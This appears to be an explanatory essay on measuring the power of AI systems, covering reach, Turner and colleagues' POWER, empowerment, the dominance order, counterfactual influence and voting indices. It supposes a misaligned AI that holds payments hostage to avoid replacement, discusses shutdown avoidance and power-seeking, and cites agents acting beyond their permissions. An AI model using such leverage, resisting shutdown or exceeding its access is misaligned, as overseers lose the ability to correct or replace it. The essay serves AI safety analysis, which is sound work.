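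The 2026 war in Iran is an example in the other direction. About 20% of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Fishman writes that Iran closed the strait to other Gulf states' tankers by striking a few ships with cheap drones and missiles, which raised energy prices sharply and forced the United States to change its war aims. Iran didn't own the oil on those tankers and couldn't choose where it went. Farrell and Newman had earlier used oil as an example of a market with no single point of control. Oil does have many sellers, but many of them ship it through the strait.

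Such power has limits. Two governments may share authority over a hub. Farrell and Newman think neither the European Union nor the United States, acting alone, could easily have forced Swift to act in 2012. In 2018, however, Swift cut off key Iranian institutions under American pressure despite EU resistance. Using a chokepoint also encourages people to find ways around it. After the United States restricted Russian firms' access to its financial system in 2014, China built its own system for clearing payments, which Fishman says now has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. It is still much smaller than Swift, but it could give China a way to keep trading in a crisis.

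An AI system's most important use of a chokepoint might be to defend its position. If engineers knew that a misaligned AI could halt payments whenever they tried to replace it, the AI might stay in place without directing anyone's affairs. The threat would work only until people had built another payment system, so its strength would depend on how long that took and whether the AI could interfere.

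An agent that controls a hub can also use it to observe activity without stopping or directing it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain Swift's records and trace the financing of terrorism. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. Such information helps an agent act in other domains, but it does not change anyone's behaviour by itself, so it counts as part of the base of power.

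### Assigned, permitted and actual reach

When an AI agent works through other people's accounts, the contents of the table depend on whether it records the agent's assigned, permitted or actual reach. Assigned reach is the people and issues that the agent's developers or users want it to affect. Permitted reach is whatever its accounts and access rules allow it to affect. Actual reach is everything it can affect in practice, including by getting around the rules or persuading someone to act for it.

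Suppose a user asks a personal agent to book a dental appointment. Its assigned reach covers the dentist's diary and the user's calendar. If it can send email from the user's account, its permitted reach includes everyone the user could write to. If a colleague once emailed the user a password, the agent's actual reach may extend to the colleague's account.

Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can access a user's emails, logins and calendar events, as Parvez notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026). OpenAI gives every Dot a browser and a computer in the cloud, and its plugins cover more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. However, a Dot can access only the apps its user has connected, and what it can do in them depends on the user's own position. Similarly, when an organisation connects ChatGPT to Google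 or Microsoft services, each user's existing permissions still apply, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* (2026). An agent that works for a finance director may therefore have far more permitted reach than one that works for an intern, even if both use the same software.

Dots also ask for approval before taking sensitive actions. This limits what they can do alone only to the extent that users read the requests. If a user approves everything, the agent has the same reach it would have without the safeguard.

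The number of people affected also depends on what counts as one agent. Each Dot serves its own user, but the same model, GPT-6 Astra, powers them all. If every copy acted independently, it would make sense to give each its own small table. But a flaw in the shared model could lead many copies to act in the same way without communicating, and their combined reach would then be a better guide to the harm they could do. The case for combining them is stronger than it was for the shareholders in Vitali and colleagues' study, who had no common source of behaviour.

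An agent's actual reach can exceed its permissions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents in a test had acted together against the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. A table of the agents' assigned tasks would not have included that company.

An analyst can establish assigned and permitted reach comparatively easily, by reading the instructions and the access settings. Actual reach has to be inferred from tests and incidents, which reveal only part of it. They can show that an agent is able to affect an outside system, but an agent that has never affected one may have been unable to or may not have tried. Actual reach matters most for judging the risk from a misaligned AI, since such a system might not keep to its assigned tasks.

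### The four test agents

| Agent | Issues | People and institutions | Degree of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | Share prices and what depends on them | Companies and investors worldwide | Usually small, and none through votes |
| Payments operator | Payments | Everyone who uses the system | Can stop all payments but cannot direct any |
| Adviser | Whatever people ask about | One billion people | Anywhere from none to large |
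| Simulator | None | None | None |

The fund has little reach, even though it owns shares in companies all over the world. Selling its shares in a company might make it harder for that company to raise money, but the fund can't choose the company's directors or strategy, so most of the cells in its table are close to zero.

The payments operator affects only one domain, and its weighted score depends on facts missing from its description. If users could switch to another system within an hour, stopping this one would be a nuisance. But if a whole country's wages and food purchases passed through it and there was no alternative, the operator could have more weighted reach than any of the others.

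The adviser ranks far above the others by number of domains and people affected. If its advice changed one decision for one in a hundred of the billion people it advises, ten million people would act differently. But the adviser would be what Dahl called a chameleon if it predicted what each person was going to do anyway and recommended that. A billion people would then appear to follow its advice even though it had no influence over any of them.

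The simulator scores zero on every version of the measure, because nobody outside the machine responds to anything it does.

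## Range of options

A measure of reach counts only what an agent can get others to do. A castaway alone on an island has no reach, even though a castaway with an axe and a boat can do far more than one without them. An analyst can capture this difference by counting the different futures an agent could bring about. This count measures power-to, and it comes close to Carlsmith's suggestion that an agent with more options has more power. Computer scientists and philosophers have made the idea precise in several ways, mostly while debating whether capable AI systems would tend to seek power.

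### Futures in a Markov decision process

Much of this work uses a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts one step at a time. The model lists every state the environment could be in. At each step the agent picks an action, and the current state and the action determine how likely each next state is. Each state has a reward, a number for how good that state is by the standard of the agent's goal. Later rewards are discounted at a rate γ between 0 and 1, so a reward *t* steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. A γ close to 1 describes a patient agent.

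A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, describe what a policy leads to by recording how much time the agent would spend in each state, with later steps discounted:

*f*(*x*) = Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(the agent is in state *x* at step *t*)

If γ is 0.5 and an agent spends one step in a hall and then stays in a kitchen forever, the record is 1 for the hall and 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 for the kitchen. The value of the policy is the sum of each entry multiplied by the reward for that state. With a reward of 0.2 for the hall and 0.8 for the kitchen, the value is 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.

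The agent's options at a state are all the different records it could produce from there. An option is a whole future, so two buttons that open the same door count as one.

### Turner and colleagues' POWER

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it with a quantity they call POWER:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*ₘₐₓ(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's current state and *R* is a possible goal, written as a reward for each state. *V*ₘₐₓ is the largest discounted total the agent could collect from *s* with that goal. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent's choices can't affect it. E is the average over an assumed distribution of goals. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a discounted total into an average per step. Otherwise, the score would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

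In a simple case, an agent chooses one of *n* end states and stays there forever. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent picks the end state with the highest reward, *m*. Its future rewards add up to γ*m*/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor (1 − γ)/γ turns this back into *m*. POWER is therefore the average of the highest of *n* random numbers. On average, *n* random numbers split the interval from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 equal gaps, and only one gap lies above the highest number, so POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1).

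This formula barely separates large agents from very large ones. An agent that can choose among 999 outcomes in one town scores 0.999, and an agent that can choose among a trillion outcomes for the whole world scores higher by less than 0.001. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to tell local power from global power.

This result comes from the assumption about goals. If rewards are spread evenly, an agent with ten options can usually find one it likes very much, so it gains little from having more. The result differs when goals are hard to satisfy. Suppose each state has a one-in-a-million chance of having reward 1 and otherwise has reward 0. POWER is then the chance that at least one of the *n* end states has the reward, 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

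| End states to choose from | POWER, evenly spread rewards | POWER, one-in-a-million rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.000002 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.632 |

The agent with a million options scores about 63,000 times as much as the agent with ten on the demanding goals, but 10% more on the evenly spread goals.

POWER accounts for how long an agent's control lasts, which Dahl's scheme left out. Suppose an agent can choose among ten states for the next step only, after which engineers move it to one fixed state permanently. With evenly spread rewards, its POWER is (1 − γ) × 0.909 + γ × 0.5. This is 0.87 when γ is 0.1, but 0.504 when γ is 0.99, barely above the 0.5 of an agent with no choice. Values of γ close to 1 are therefore better for studying permanent disempowerment.

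The formula also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy for its goal. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, an agent could reach five end states, but reaching two of them requires choosing one particular action from an astronomical number. With evenly spread rewards, the agent scores 0.5 while it acts at random, 0.75 once it knows how to reach three of the end states, and 0.83 once it knows how to reach all five. Under this version, an AI system can gain power just by learning how its environment works.

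### Why more options usually mean more POWER

An agent's POWER score can depend heavily on the goals one assumes. If the only goal considered is to be switched off, an agent has the most POWER when it is already off. Turner and colleagues deal with this by comparing positions across rearrangements of a goal, which assign the same rewards to different states.

Suppose the left door leads to one end state and the right door leads to a choice of three. The goal gives a reward of 1 to one of these four states and 0 to the others. The agent has more POWER behind the right door for three of the four possible goals, and more behind the left door for the other one.

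Their theorem extends this reasoning to any probability distribution over goals with bounded rewards. Suppose the options at state A contain a copy of the options at state B, so that relabeling the states turns B's options into some of A's. (Options that aren't uniquely best for any goal don't count.) Then, of the rearrangements of the distribution made by swapping which states get which rewards, at least as many give A more POWER than B as give B more than A. In this sense, states with more options have more POWER for most goals.

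Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a small map. If the agent is shut down, it stays in one state forever. On the left of the map, it can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but it must come straight back. On the right, it can stay in either of two states. With uniformly distributed rewards and a very patient agent, POWER is 0.5 for shutdown, 0.58 on the left and 0.67 on the right. Designers often model shutdown as a single state with no way out, so Turner and colleagues conclude that most goals give an agent reason to avoid it.

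Thorstad objects that rearrangements are little evidence of how any actual agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give him a reason to rob her, and there are many more such swaps if he could also blackmail or murder her. But having more possible crimes to choose from doesn't make him more likely to commit one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems from perfect planners to many other ways of making decisions. It also shows that a greater proportion of the possible settings lead to power-seeking as more power is at stake. The result therefore depends much less on ideal agents, but it is still based on counting possible settings, and Thorstad doubts that training resembles a random draw from them.

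The dispute is about what AI systems will want, so it is a weaker objection to using POWER to measure what they could do. Thorstad himself points out that an agent could have a lot of POWER and use it to save the whales. Turner and colleagues also show that agents do not always move towards more POWER. In one of their examples, an agent can go to a position with a POWER of 0.75 or to one with a POWER of 0.67. The lower-scoring position is the better choice for two-thirds of goals, because going to the other would be a detour.

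### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure that requires no assumption about goals. They called it empowerment and defined it as the capacity of the channel between an agent's actions, *A*, and the state of its environment a set number of steps later, *S*:

Empowerment = the maximum of *I*(*A*; *S*) over all the ways the agent could mix its actions

*I*(*A*; *S*) is the mutual information between the agent's actions *A* and the later state *S*. It measures, in bits, how much an observer would learn about the later state from knowing what the agent did. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is log₂ *n*, where *n* is the number of states the agent could reach. One reachable state gives 0 bits, two give 1 bit, ten give 3.3 bits and a million give 19.9 bits.

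Empowerment rises by one bit each time the number of options doubles, so it keeps rising where POWER levels off. It also adds up across separate domains. An agent that can choose one of ten outcomes in each of three unconnected markets has 1,000 possible combinations and an empowerment of about 10 bits, three times what it would have in one market. With evenly spread rewards, its POWER rises only from 0.909 for one market to 0.999 for all three. Empowerment is therefore a better measure of how widely an agent's control extends.

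Empowerment also falls when the agent's actions are unreliable. Suppose an agent has two buttons that produce different results. If each button always produces its own result, empowerment is 1 bit. If each produces the other button's result 10% of the time, empowerment drops to 0.53 bits. If each result comes up half the time whichever button the agent presses, empowerment is zero.

Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment for depending on an arbitrary number of steps. In one of their examples, the score alternates between two values depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even. They also show that empowerment can miss control over the path an agent takes. Suppose two restaurants each offer two lunches and two dinners. In one, each lunch comes with a fixed dinner, while in the other the diner can combine them freely. Both restaurants have two possible states at lunchtime and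 two at dinnertime, so the diner's empowerment is 1 bit at each time in either restaurant. But if rewards are evenly spread, the best choices give an average of 0.67 per meal when the diner can combine meals freely, against 0.62 when dinners are fixed. Turner and colleagues accept that measuring the capacity between an agent's actions and its whole future path could fix this.

### The dominance order

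Another approach compares the futures themselves without reducing them to a number. In the dominance order, position A has at least as much power as position B if every future open from B is also open from A. Oberman (2026) explains in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that this is equivalent to an agent being able to do at least as well from A as from B, whatever its goal. The rule resembles Dahl's strict test for comparing the scope of two actors' power.

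Some important comparisons pass this test. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the example of survival. A destroyed agent has only one future, in which it does nothing. If it had survived, it could have produced roughly the same future by choosing to do nothing, or it could have done something else. Free information also passes, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned.

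However, most real choices involve giving something up, so neither position contains all the futures of the other. Oberman's example is a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can travel. A head of state can do many things that a private citizen can't, but may be unable to live unnoticed, so the dominance order doesn't rank the head of state higher.

When the dominance order ranks a pair, POWER and empowerment both rank it the same way. The two measures can differ only on the remaining pairs, and ranking those pairs requires a further assumption, such as a distribution of goals or a number of steps.

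### Tarsney's limit on complete rankings

Tarsney proves that there is no way to complete a partial ranking of positions without knowing something about agents' goals. He models positions as decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to final outcomes, and considers agents whose goals come from a random process. The process must not favour any outcome in advance, it must leave every goal possible, and it must almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. No complete ranking of positions can guarantee, for every such process, that an agent is at least as likely to choose a higher-ranked position as a lower-ranked one.

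His proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent with a veto can rule out one of them, after which each of the other nine has a probability of 1/9. An agent with a boost can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, giving it a probability of 3/12 while the other nine have 1/12 each. The expected value of each position depends on how easily the agent is satisfied:

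| The agent's goal | With the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Nearly all agents will choose the veto if nearly all are easy to please, or the boost if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney's conditions allow both cases, so neither position can rank higher in general.

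An analyst can still calculate a single number. Tarsney considers one that averages the highest probability the agent could give to each possible set of outcomes. The boost scores 0.58 and the veto 0.56. But people who mainly want to prevent a catastrophe would be right to choose the veto, and it would be odd to say they had chosen less power. Analysts can use the measure as long as they don't assume its ranking holds for every purpose.

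The difficulty largely disappears when power is absolute or nearly so. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can bring about every future that any other position offers, so its position ranks highest in the dominance order and no goal gives an agent reason to prefer another. The same is roughly true of near-absolute power, because an agent's prospects change only slightly when its control falls slightly short. Turner and colleagues similarly show that POWER is greatest when an agent can move to any state in one step and stay there.

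Tarsney concludes that the usefulness of power predicts more about AI systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than about systems with many strong rivals. Measures of power are also more informative in extreme cases, because in less extreme ones they conflict, as Dahl's components do.

Even absolute power in this sense need not take power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the order. When people want different things and refuse to give way, one person can guarantee an outcome only if the others cannot prevent it. Counting one agent's options does not show which of these situations the agent is in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet understand when seeking POWER takes power from others.

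### Dreamland

Thorstad describes a case in which counting options badly mismeasures an agent's power. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of all the options in the rest of the environment. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that most rearrangements of a goal give the agent at least as much POWER in Dreamland as in a room from which it could still affect people.

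Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for the argument that AI systems would resist being shut down. If the systems would prefer a Dreamland, designers can avoid the danger by giving them one. But a capable agent might see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike and treat them as it would treat a single shutdown state. Its preferences would then not depend on the number of states, so counting them could not show that it would avoid shutdown either.

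POWER and empowerment can both give a higher score to an agent with many trivial options than to one with a few important options. With evenly spread rewards, POWER is 0.999999 for an agent that can choose among a million ways of counting sheep and 0.909 for an agent that can choose among ten futures for a country. The first agent has 19.9 bits of empowerment and the second has 3.3.

A defender of POWER can reply that the assumed goals are at fault. If every goal gives the same reward to all the sheep-counting states, an agent in Dreamland scores 0.5, the same as an agent with no options, however many states there are. Similarly, if an analyst measures empowerment over the world outside the machine, the agent in Dreamland has 0 bits. Either repair works, but it requires someone to decide which differences between states matter. That decision is easy for counting sheep but harder for an AI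 system that is designing a virus or a currency inside the machine, since its work affects no one until it leaves. The theorem can't determine which differences matter, because rearranging a goal would give the sheep-counting states different rewards again.

### Oberman's four requirements

Oberman studies a person who takes advice from an AI system that can do nothing except talk. He sets four requirements for a measure of power in this setting:

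1. It does not depend on an assumed spread of goals.
2. It measures an agent's ability to change outcomes, and gives no credit for good outcomes that would happen anyway.
3. It is exactly zero when the AI system's messages have no effect, and equals the power of an agent acting directly when the person always obeys.
4. It allows one to subtract what a person can now attain from what they could attain at the start, so that the result is a measure of loss.

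He argues that POWER fails the first two. The table of evenly spread and one-in-a-million rewards shows how much the assumed goals matter. As for luck, if the assumed goals all give a reward of 0.95 to life in a comfortable prison cell, a prisoner who can never leave and has no choices has a POWER of 0.95. That is more than a free person has when choosing among ten futures with evenly spread rewards. Even without such a bias, an agent with no choices scores 0.5, so a score above zero doesn't show that the agent controls anything.

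An analyst could remove much of the luck by subtracting the score of an agent that acts at random from the score of one that acts well. Turner and colleagues' version for imperfect agents can be used to calculate the random agent's score. With evenly spread rewards, the difference is 0 for one option, 0.17 for two and 0.41 for ten. The prisoner also scores 0, because choosing well makes no difference in the cell.

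The dependence on goals is harder to remove, but a defender can say it is sometimes unavoidable. Oberman doesn't need a spread of goals because he measures loss by one particular person's goals. But nobody knows in advance what a misaligned AI will want, so an estimate of how well it could achieve its aims has to consider many possible goals. Turner and colleagues' theorem also holds for every spread of bounded rewards, but only where one set of options contains a copy of another.

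Oberman accepts that empowerment meets his first two requirements, but says it fails the fourth because it has no connection to what anyone values. If a person loses the choice between two careers and gains a choice among four ringtones, their empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2. The dominance order avoids these problems, but it leaves so many pairs unranked that it cannot give a number for how much someone has lost. Oberman's measure of human power therefore starts from what a person can guarantee by their own standards.

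### The four test agents

The scores below use evenly spread rewards and assume that each choice is permanent.

| Agent | Counting every state | Counting only differences to others |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | POWER near 1, many bits | Depends on how far its trades move prices |
| Payments operator | POWER 0.67, 1 bit | POWER 0.67, 1 bit |
| Adviser | POWER near 1, many bits | Depends on how people respond |
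| Simulator | POWER 0.999999, 19.9 bits | POWER 0.5, 0 bits |

The simulator is a small version of Dreamland. If every internal state counts as an option, it ranks far above the payments operator, even though it can't affect anyone and the operator might be able to stop a country's wages. The operator's choice counts as only one bit because it has two options, to run the system or to stop it, and a measure of options doesn't include how much depends on the choice.

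The fund can hold an enormous number of portfolios, but many would make little difference to anyone else. The adviser can also give an enormous variety of advice, which matters only if people respond to it. Suppose each person is choosing between two products and picks the one the adviser recommends 51% of the time. The adviser then has about 0.0003 bits of empowerment over each person. If it advises a billion people separately and they respond independently, the total is about 290,000 bits. If it has to recommend the same product to everyone, the total cannot exceed 1 bit. Personalised advice can therefore give the adviser far more empowerment than a broadcast, even when it barely changes any one person's behaviour.

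If only effects on others count, the dominance order ranks the payments operator above the simulator, because the simulator can only leave the world alone, while the operator can do that or stop payments. It does not rank the operator against the fund, because the operator cannot move share prices as the fund can, and the fund cannot stop payments by trading shares.

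## Difference made to outcomes

An agent's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happens when it acts and what would have happened otherwise. An analyst can use this to measure how much depends on each choice, which a count of options leaves out.

### Dahl's formula

The simplest version is the formula Dahl used for the amount of power:

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Here *p*₁ is the probability that someone responds in a certain way if the agent takes a certain action, and *p*₂ is the probability of the same response if the agent doesn't take it.

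Dahl imagines a student, Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays if nobody mentions it. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1%, *M* is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it and the chance rises to 99%, *M* is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Dahl and Jones are the same in both cases, so *M* describes a particular action. To measure what an agent could do, an analyst has to find its most effective action.

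*M* can also be negative. In another of Dahl's examples, a son would stay home if his father said nothing, but always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn. *M* is then 0 − 1 = −1. Dahl admits that people don't ordinarily call this power. But a father who noticed the pattern could use it by asking for the opposite of what he wanted.

The sign depends on which response the analyst chooses to count as positive, and the agent's intentions don't enter the formula. This is useful for studying a misaligned AI, because an analyst can measure its influence without knowing its aims. However, *M* doesn't distinguish intended effects from accidental ones.

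### The chameleon problem

The formula requires two probabilities that differ only because of the agent's action, and historical records rarely supply them. Dahl's chameleon is the senator who copies the expected majority. If he always guesses right, his voting record gives an *M* of 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible score. But his true score is 0, because the Senate would have reached the same decisions if he had stayed silent.

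Dahl treats the votes of a chameleon, a senator who predicts the winning side and votes with it, as doing nothing. This requires a record of senators' earlier efforts to influence the outcome, which his own study lacked. The order of events can help show who has influence. Dahl describes a company president who announces every new policy and always secures compliance. An investigator then discovers that the head of sales proposed each policy to the president first. But the order of events can't be used to identify a chameleon that predicts well enough to speak first, as a capable AI system might.

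Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose measuring a platform's power by how much it can change its users' behaviour. In an experiment, for example, a platform might change its recommendations for a random group of viewers and compare what they watch with what everyone else watches. The result is only a lower bound on the platform's power, because an action that nobody tried may have a larger effect.

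Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning what people will do from steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They prove that a firm's power over its users limits how much extra accuracy it can gain by steering them. A firm with very little of this power can do almost no better than predict what people would have done anyway.

Accuracy is also a poor sign of influence because a forecast can turn out wrong as a result of its own influence. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts that change traffic. If a forecast warns of a jam and enough drivers choose other roads in response, the jam may never form.

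### The largest shift from the baseline

Dahl's formula covers one response at a time. Oberman extends the idea to whole futures, for the case of an AI system that can only give advice. His baseline is what would happen if the person it advises acted without the system. The system's power is the largest shift from this baseline that its choice of messages could cause. Oberman describes Dahl's definition of power as the same idea in prose.

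He measures the shift by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to any one event. Suppose a worker's plans for tomorrow change as follows:

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the train | 70% | 50% |
| Drives | 20% | 20% |
| Stays at home | 10% | 30% |

The chance of taking the train falls by 20 percentage points and the chance of staying at home rises by 20. No event changes by more than that, including combined events such as "travels to work", so the distance is 0.2. This is also the total probability that moved from some outcomes to others.

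Suppose someone follows a system's advice on 20% of decisions and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The advice can then change the probability of any one choice by at most 0.2. The change is 0.2 if the system recommends something the person would never have done. If they would have done it half the time anyway, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, a change of 0.1.

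A small cap on each decision does not guarantee a small effect over time. Oberman gives an example with a good state and a bad state, where nobody can leave the bad state. Without the AI system, the person would stay in the good state forever. If they follow its advice 20% of the time, and it always directs them to the bad state, they have an 11% chance of still being in the good state after ten decisions. With a discount rate γ of 0.99, the shift in their whole future is about 0.95. The measure therefore captures permanent effects, which Dahl's formula leaves out.

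However, total variation doesn't reflect how much outcomes differ. A 20% chance that someone buys a different brand of tea and a 20% chance that they start a war both count as 0.2. Oberman acknowledges this weakness. At the extreme, an agent certain to change one harmless detail of the future scores 1, the same as an agent certain to end civilisation. Analysts can't use the measure to distinguish local power from global power unless they first decide which outcomes to look at.

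*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to discourage AI systems from causing unnecessary damage. A penalty for making the original state unreachable is the same whether an agent breaks one vase or a hundred. The paper's alternative averages how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state, so breaking more vases brings a larger penalty.

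Another repair is to specify how far apart outcomes are. Hardt and colleagues do this in their formula for a platform's power:

*P* = max over actions *f* of the average over users *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_f(*u*))]

Here *z*(*u*) is what user *u* does now, *z*_f(*u*) is what they would do if the platform took action *f*, and dist is the chosen distance between the two. E is the average over chance events. Suppose a platform's most effective change would make half its viewers watch 30 more minutes of news a week and the other half watch 10 fewer. *P* is then 20 minutes, because it averages the sizes of the shifts regardless of their direction.

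An average per user ignores the number of users, so a platform with a hundred viewers could score as high as one with a billion. Multiplying by the number of users fixes that. Choosing a distance measure is harder. Minutes of viewing are easy to compare, but there is no agreed distance between a failed harvest and a military coup, so Dahl's lack of a common unit for power is a problem here too. An analyst who cares about disempowerment could avoid a single scale by listing a few important outcomes, such as whether people can replace their government or shut down a data centre, and reporting how much an AI system could change the probability of each.

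### Choosing a baseline

Suppose an AI system directs the cranes at a port, and 95% of ships unload on time. Its influence depends on what one imagines in its place:

| Baseline | Ships that would unload on time | Difference the system makes |
|---|---|---|
| Absent: the port never installed it and kept its human dispatchers | 90% | 5 points |
| Idle: it stops working today, after the dispatchers have left | 10% | 85 points |
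| Replaced: another company's system takes over today | 94% | 1 point |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 5 points are the effect of the port's decision to install the system. The 85 points show how much the port now depends on the system, and therefore how much harm the system could threaten to cause by stopping. The 1 point shows how little it matters which of the two systems is in charge.

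The idle baseline is the best guide to a misaligned AI's bargaining strength, but only for as long as it would take to bring the dispatchers back. Comparing the AI with a well-behaved system would show how much its aims affect the result. But if the likely replacement had the same flaw, comparing the AI with that replacement would show almost no difference, even if either system would do enormous harm.

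Researchers who train AI systems to avoid side effects face the same choice. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a customer. If the baseline is the state of the restaurant when the agent started, the eaten sushi counts as a change. In their experiments, penalising such changes led agents to take the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent is not penalised when the customer eats the sushi, because that would have happened anyway. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) adds that a baseline fixed at the start would also count the movement of a clock's hands as a change.

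An analyst can also compare each action separately with doing nothing at that moment. The analyst has to look ahead, because effects can be delayed. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase breaks only when it reaches the end, so a comparison made straight after the action would show no damage.

Baselines also become harder to estimate over time. Oberman notes that when a person first starts using an AI system, one could in principle observe how they behave without it. Years later, they may have lost skills through disuse, so their original behaviour no longer shows what they would do if the system disappeared.

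### Voting power

When several agents contribute to a result, each one's influence depends on what the others do. Voting is the simplest case, and political scientists and mathematicians have studied it closely.

From 1958 to 1972, the six members of the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had 17 votes between them. France, Germany and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass, so Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other supporters had exactly 11. *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) points out that this could never happen, because every other member had an even number of votes. Luxembourg therefore had no influence on any result, despite holding about 6% of the votes.

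Felsenthal and Machover (2003) explain in *A Priori Voting Power* how to calculate each member's influence. The British scientist Lionel Penrose devised a method, later reinvented by the American lawyer John Banzhaf, which assumes that every member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest. A member is decisive if changing its vote would change the result. The five members other than Belgium can vote in 32 ways. Belgium is decisive in the six where the Netherlands and exactly two of the three large members vote yes, with or without Luxembourg, so its chance of being decisive is 6/32, or 0.1875. The Banzhaf index divides each member's chance by the sum of all members' chances, so that the scores add up to 1.

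In the Shapley–Shubik index, members join a proposal's supporters one at a time, in random order. A member's score is the proportion of orders in which its votes bring the total up to the quota.

| Member | Votes | Chance of being decisive | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 0.3125 | 0.238 | 0.233 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 0.1875 | 0.143 | 0.150 |
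| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two indices are close here, but Felsenthal and Machover argue that they measure different things. They interpret the Shapley–Shubik index as an estimate of the share a member could expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide. The chance of being decisive measures influence over whether a proposal passes, so it is closer to Dahl's idea. They also cite research on companies with a few big shareholders and many small ones, in which the Banzhaf index matched experts' judgements of the big shareholders' power much better than the Shapley–Shubik index did.

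An index whose values always add up to 1 can hide a loss of power. If three people decide by majority, each has a 0.5 chance of being decisive. If they switch to a rule that requires unanimity, that chance falls to 0.25, but each person's value on both indices stays at one-third. The chance of being decisive is therefore more useful than a share for assessing the risk of disempowerment, where everyone might lose influence together.

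All these figures rest on the assumption that the voting rule is the only source of influence. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) argues that the usual account of Luxembourg as powerless is too simple. When the Council acted without a proposal from the European Commission, a measure also needed the support of at least four members. France, Germany and Italy together had 12 votes but were only three members, so Luxembourg could make the difference by joining them. It could also have gained influence by forming a bloc with Belgium and the Netherlands. If any two of them could commit all three, Luxembourg's chance of being decisive would have been 0.1875, the same as that of its larger partners. Luxembourg also had influence that did not depend on votes. Its prime minister, Pierre Werner, helped to negotiate the compromise during the crisis of 1965 and 1966, when France boycotted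 the Council.

### Several AI systems acting together

Suppose either of two AI systems can shut down a city's water supply alone, and both decide to do so. If engineers had removed either one beforehand, the other would still have cut off the water. Neither system makes a difference individually, so Dahl's formula gives each a score of 0. Removing both would have kept the water running, so their joint score is 1. The sum of their individual scores is 0, so it misses all of their power.

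Voting indices partly solve this by considering cases in which the other system holds back. Each system is decisive in half of the cases, so its score is 0.5. But suppose there are ten systems, any of which could cut off the water. One of them is decisive only when the other nine all hold back. If each is equally likely to act or not, the chance of this is 1 in 512, or about 0.002, although the group still decides whether the water is cut off. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each system 0.1, so the scores at least add up to 1.

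Neither index shows how dangerous the arrangement is. If the water stops only when all ten systems agree, each system is again decisive in 1 case out of 512, and its Shapley–Shubik index is again 0.1. Yet a single misaligned AI could cut off the water in the first arrangement but not in the second, where any well-behaved system could prevent it. An analyst has to test groups of systems to tell these arrangements apart.

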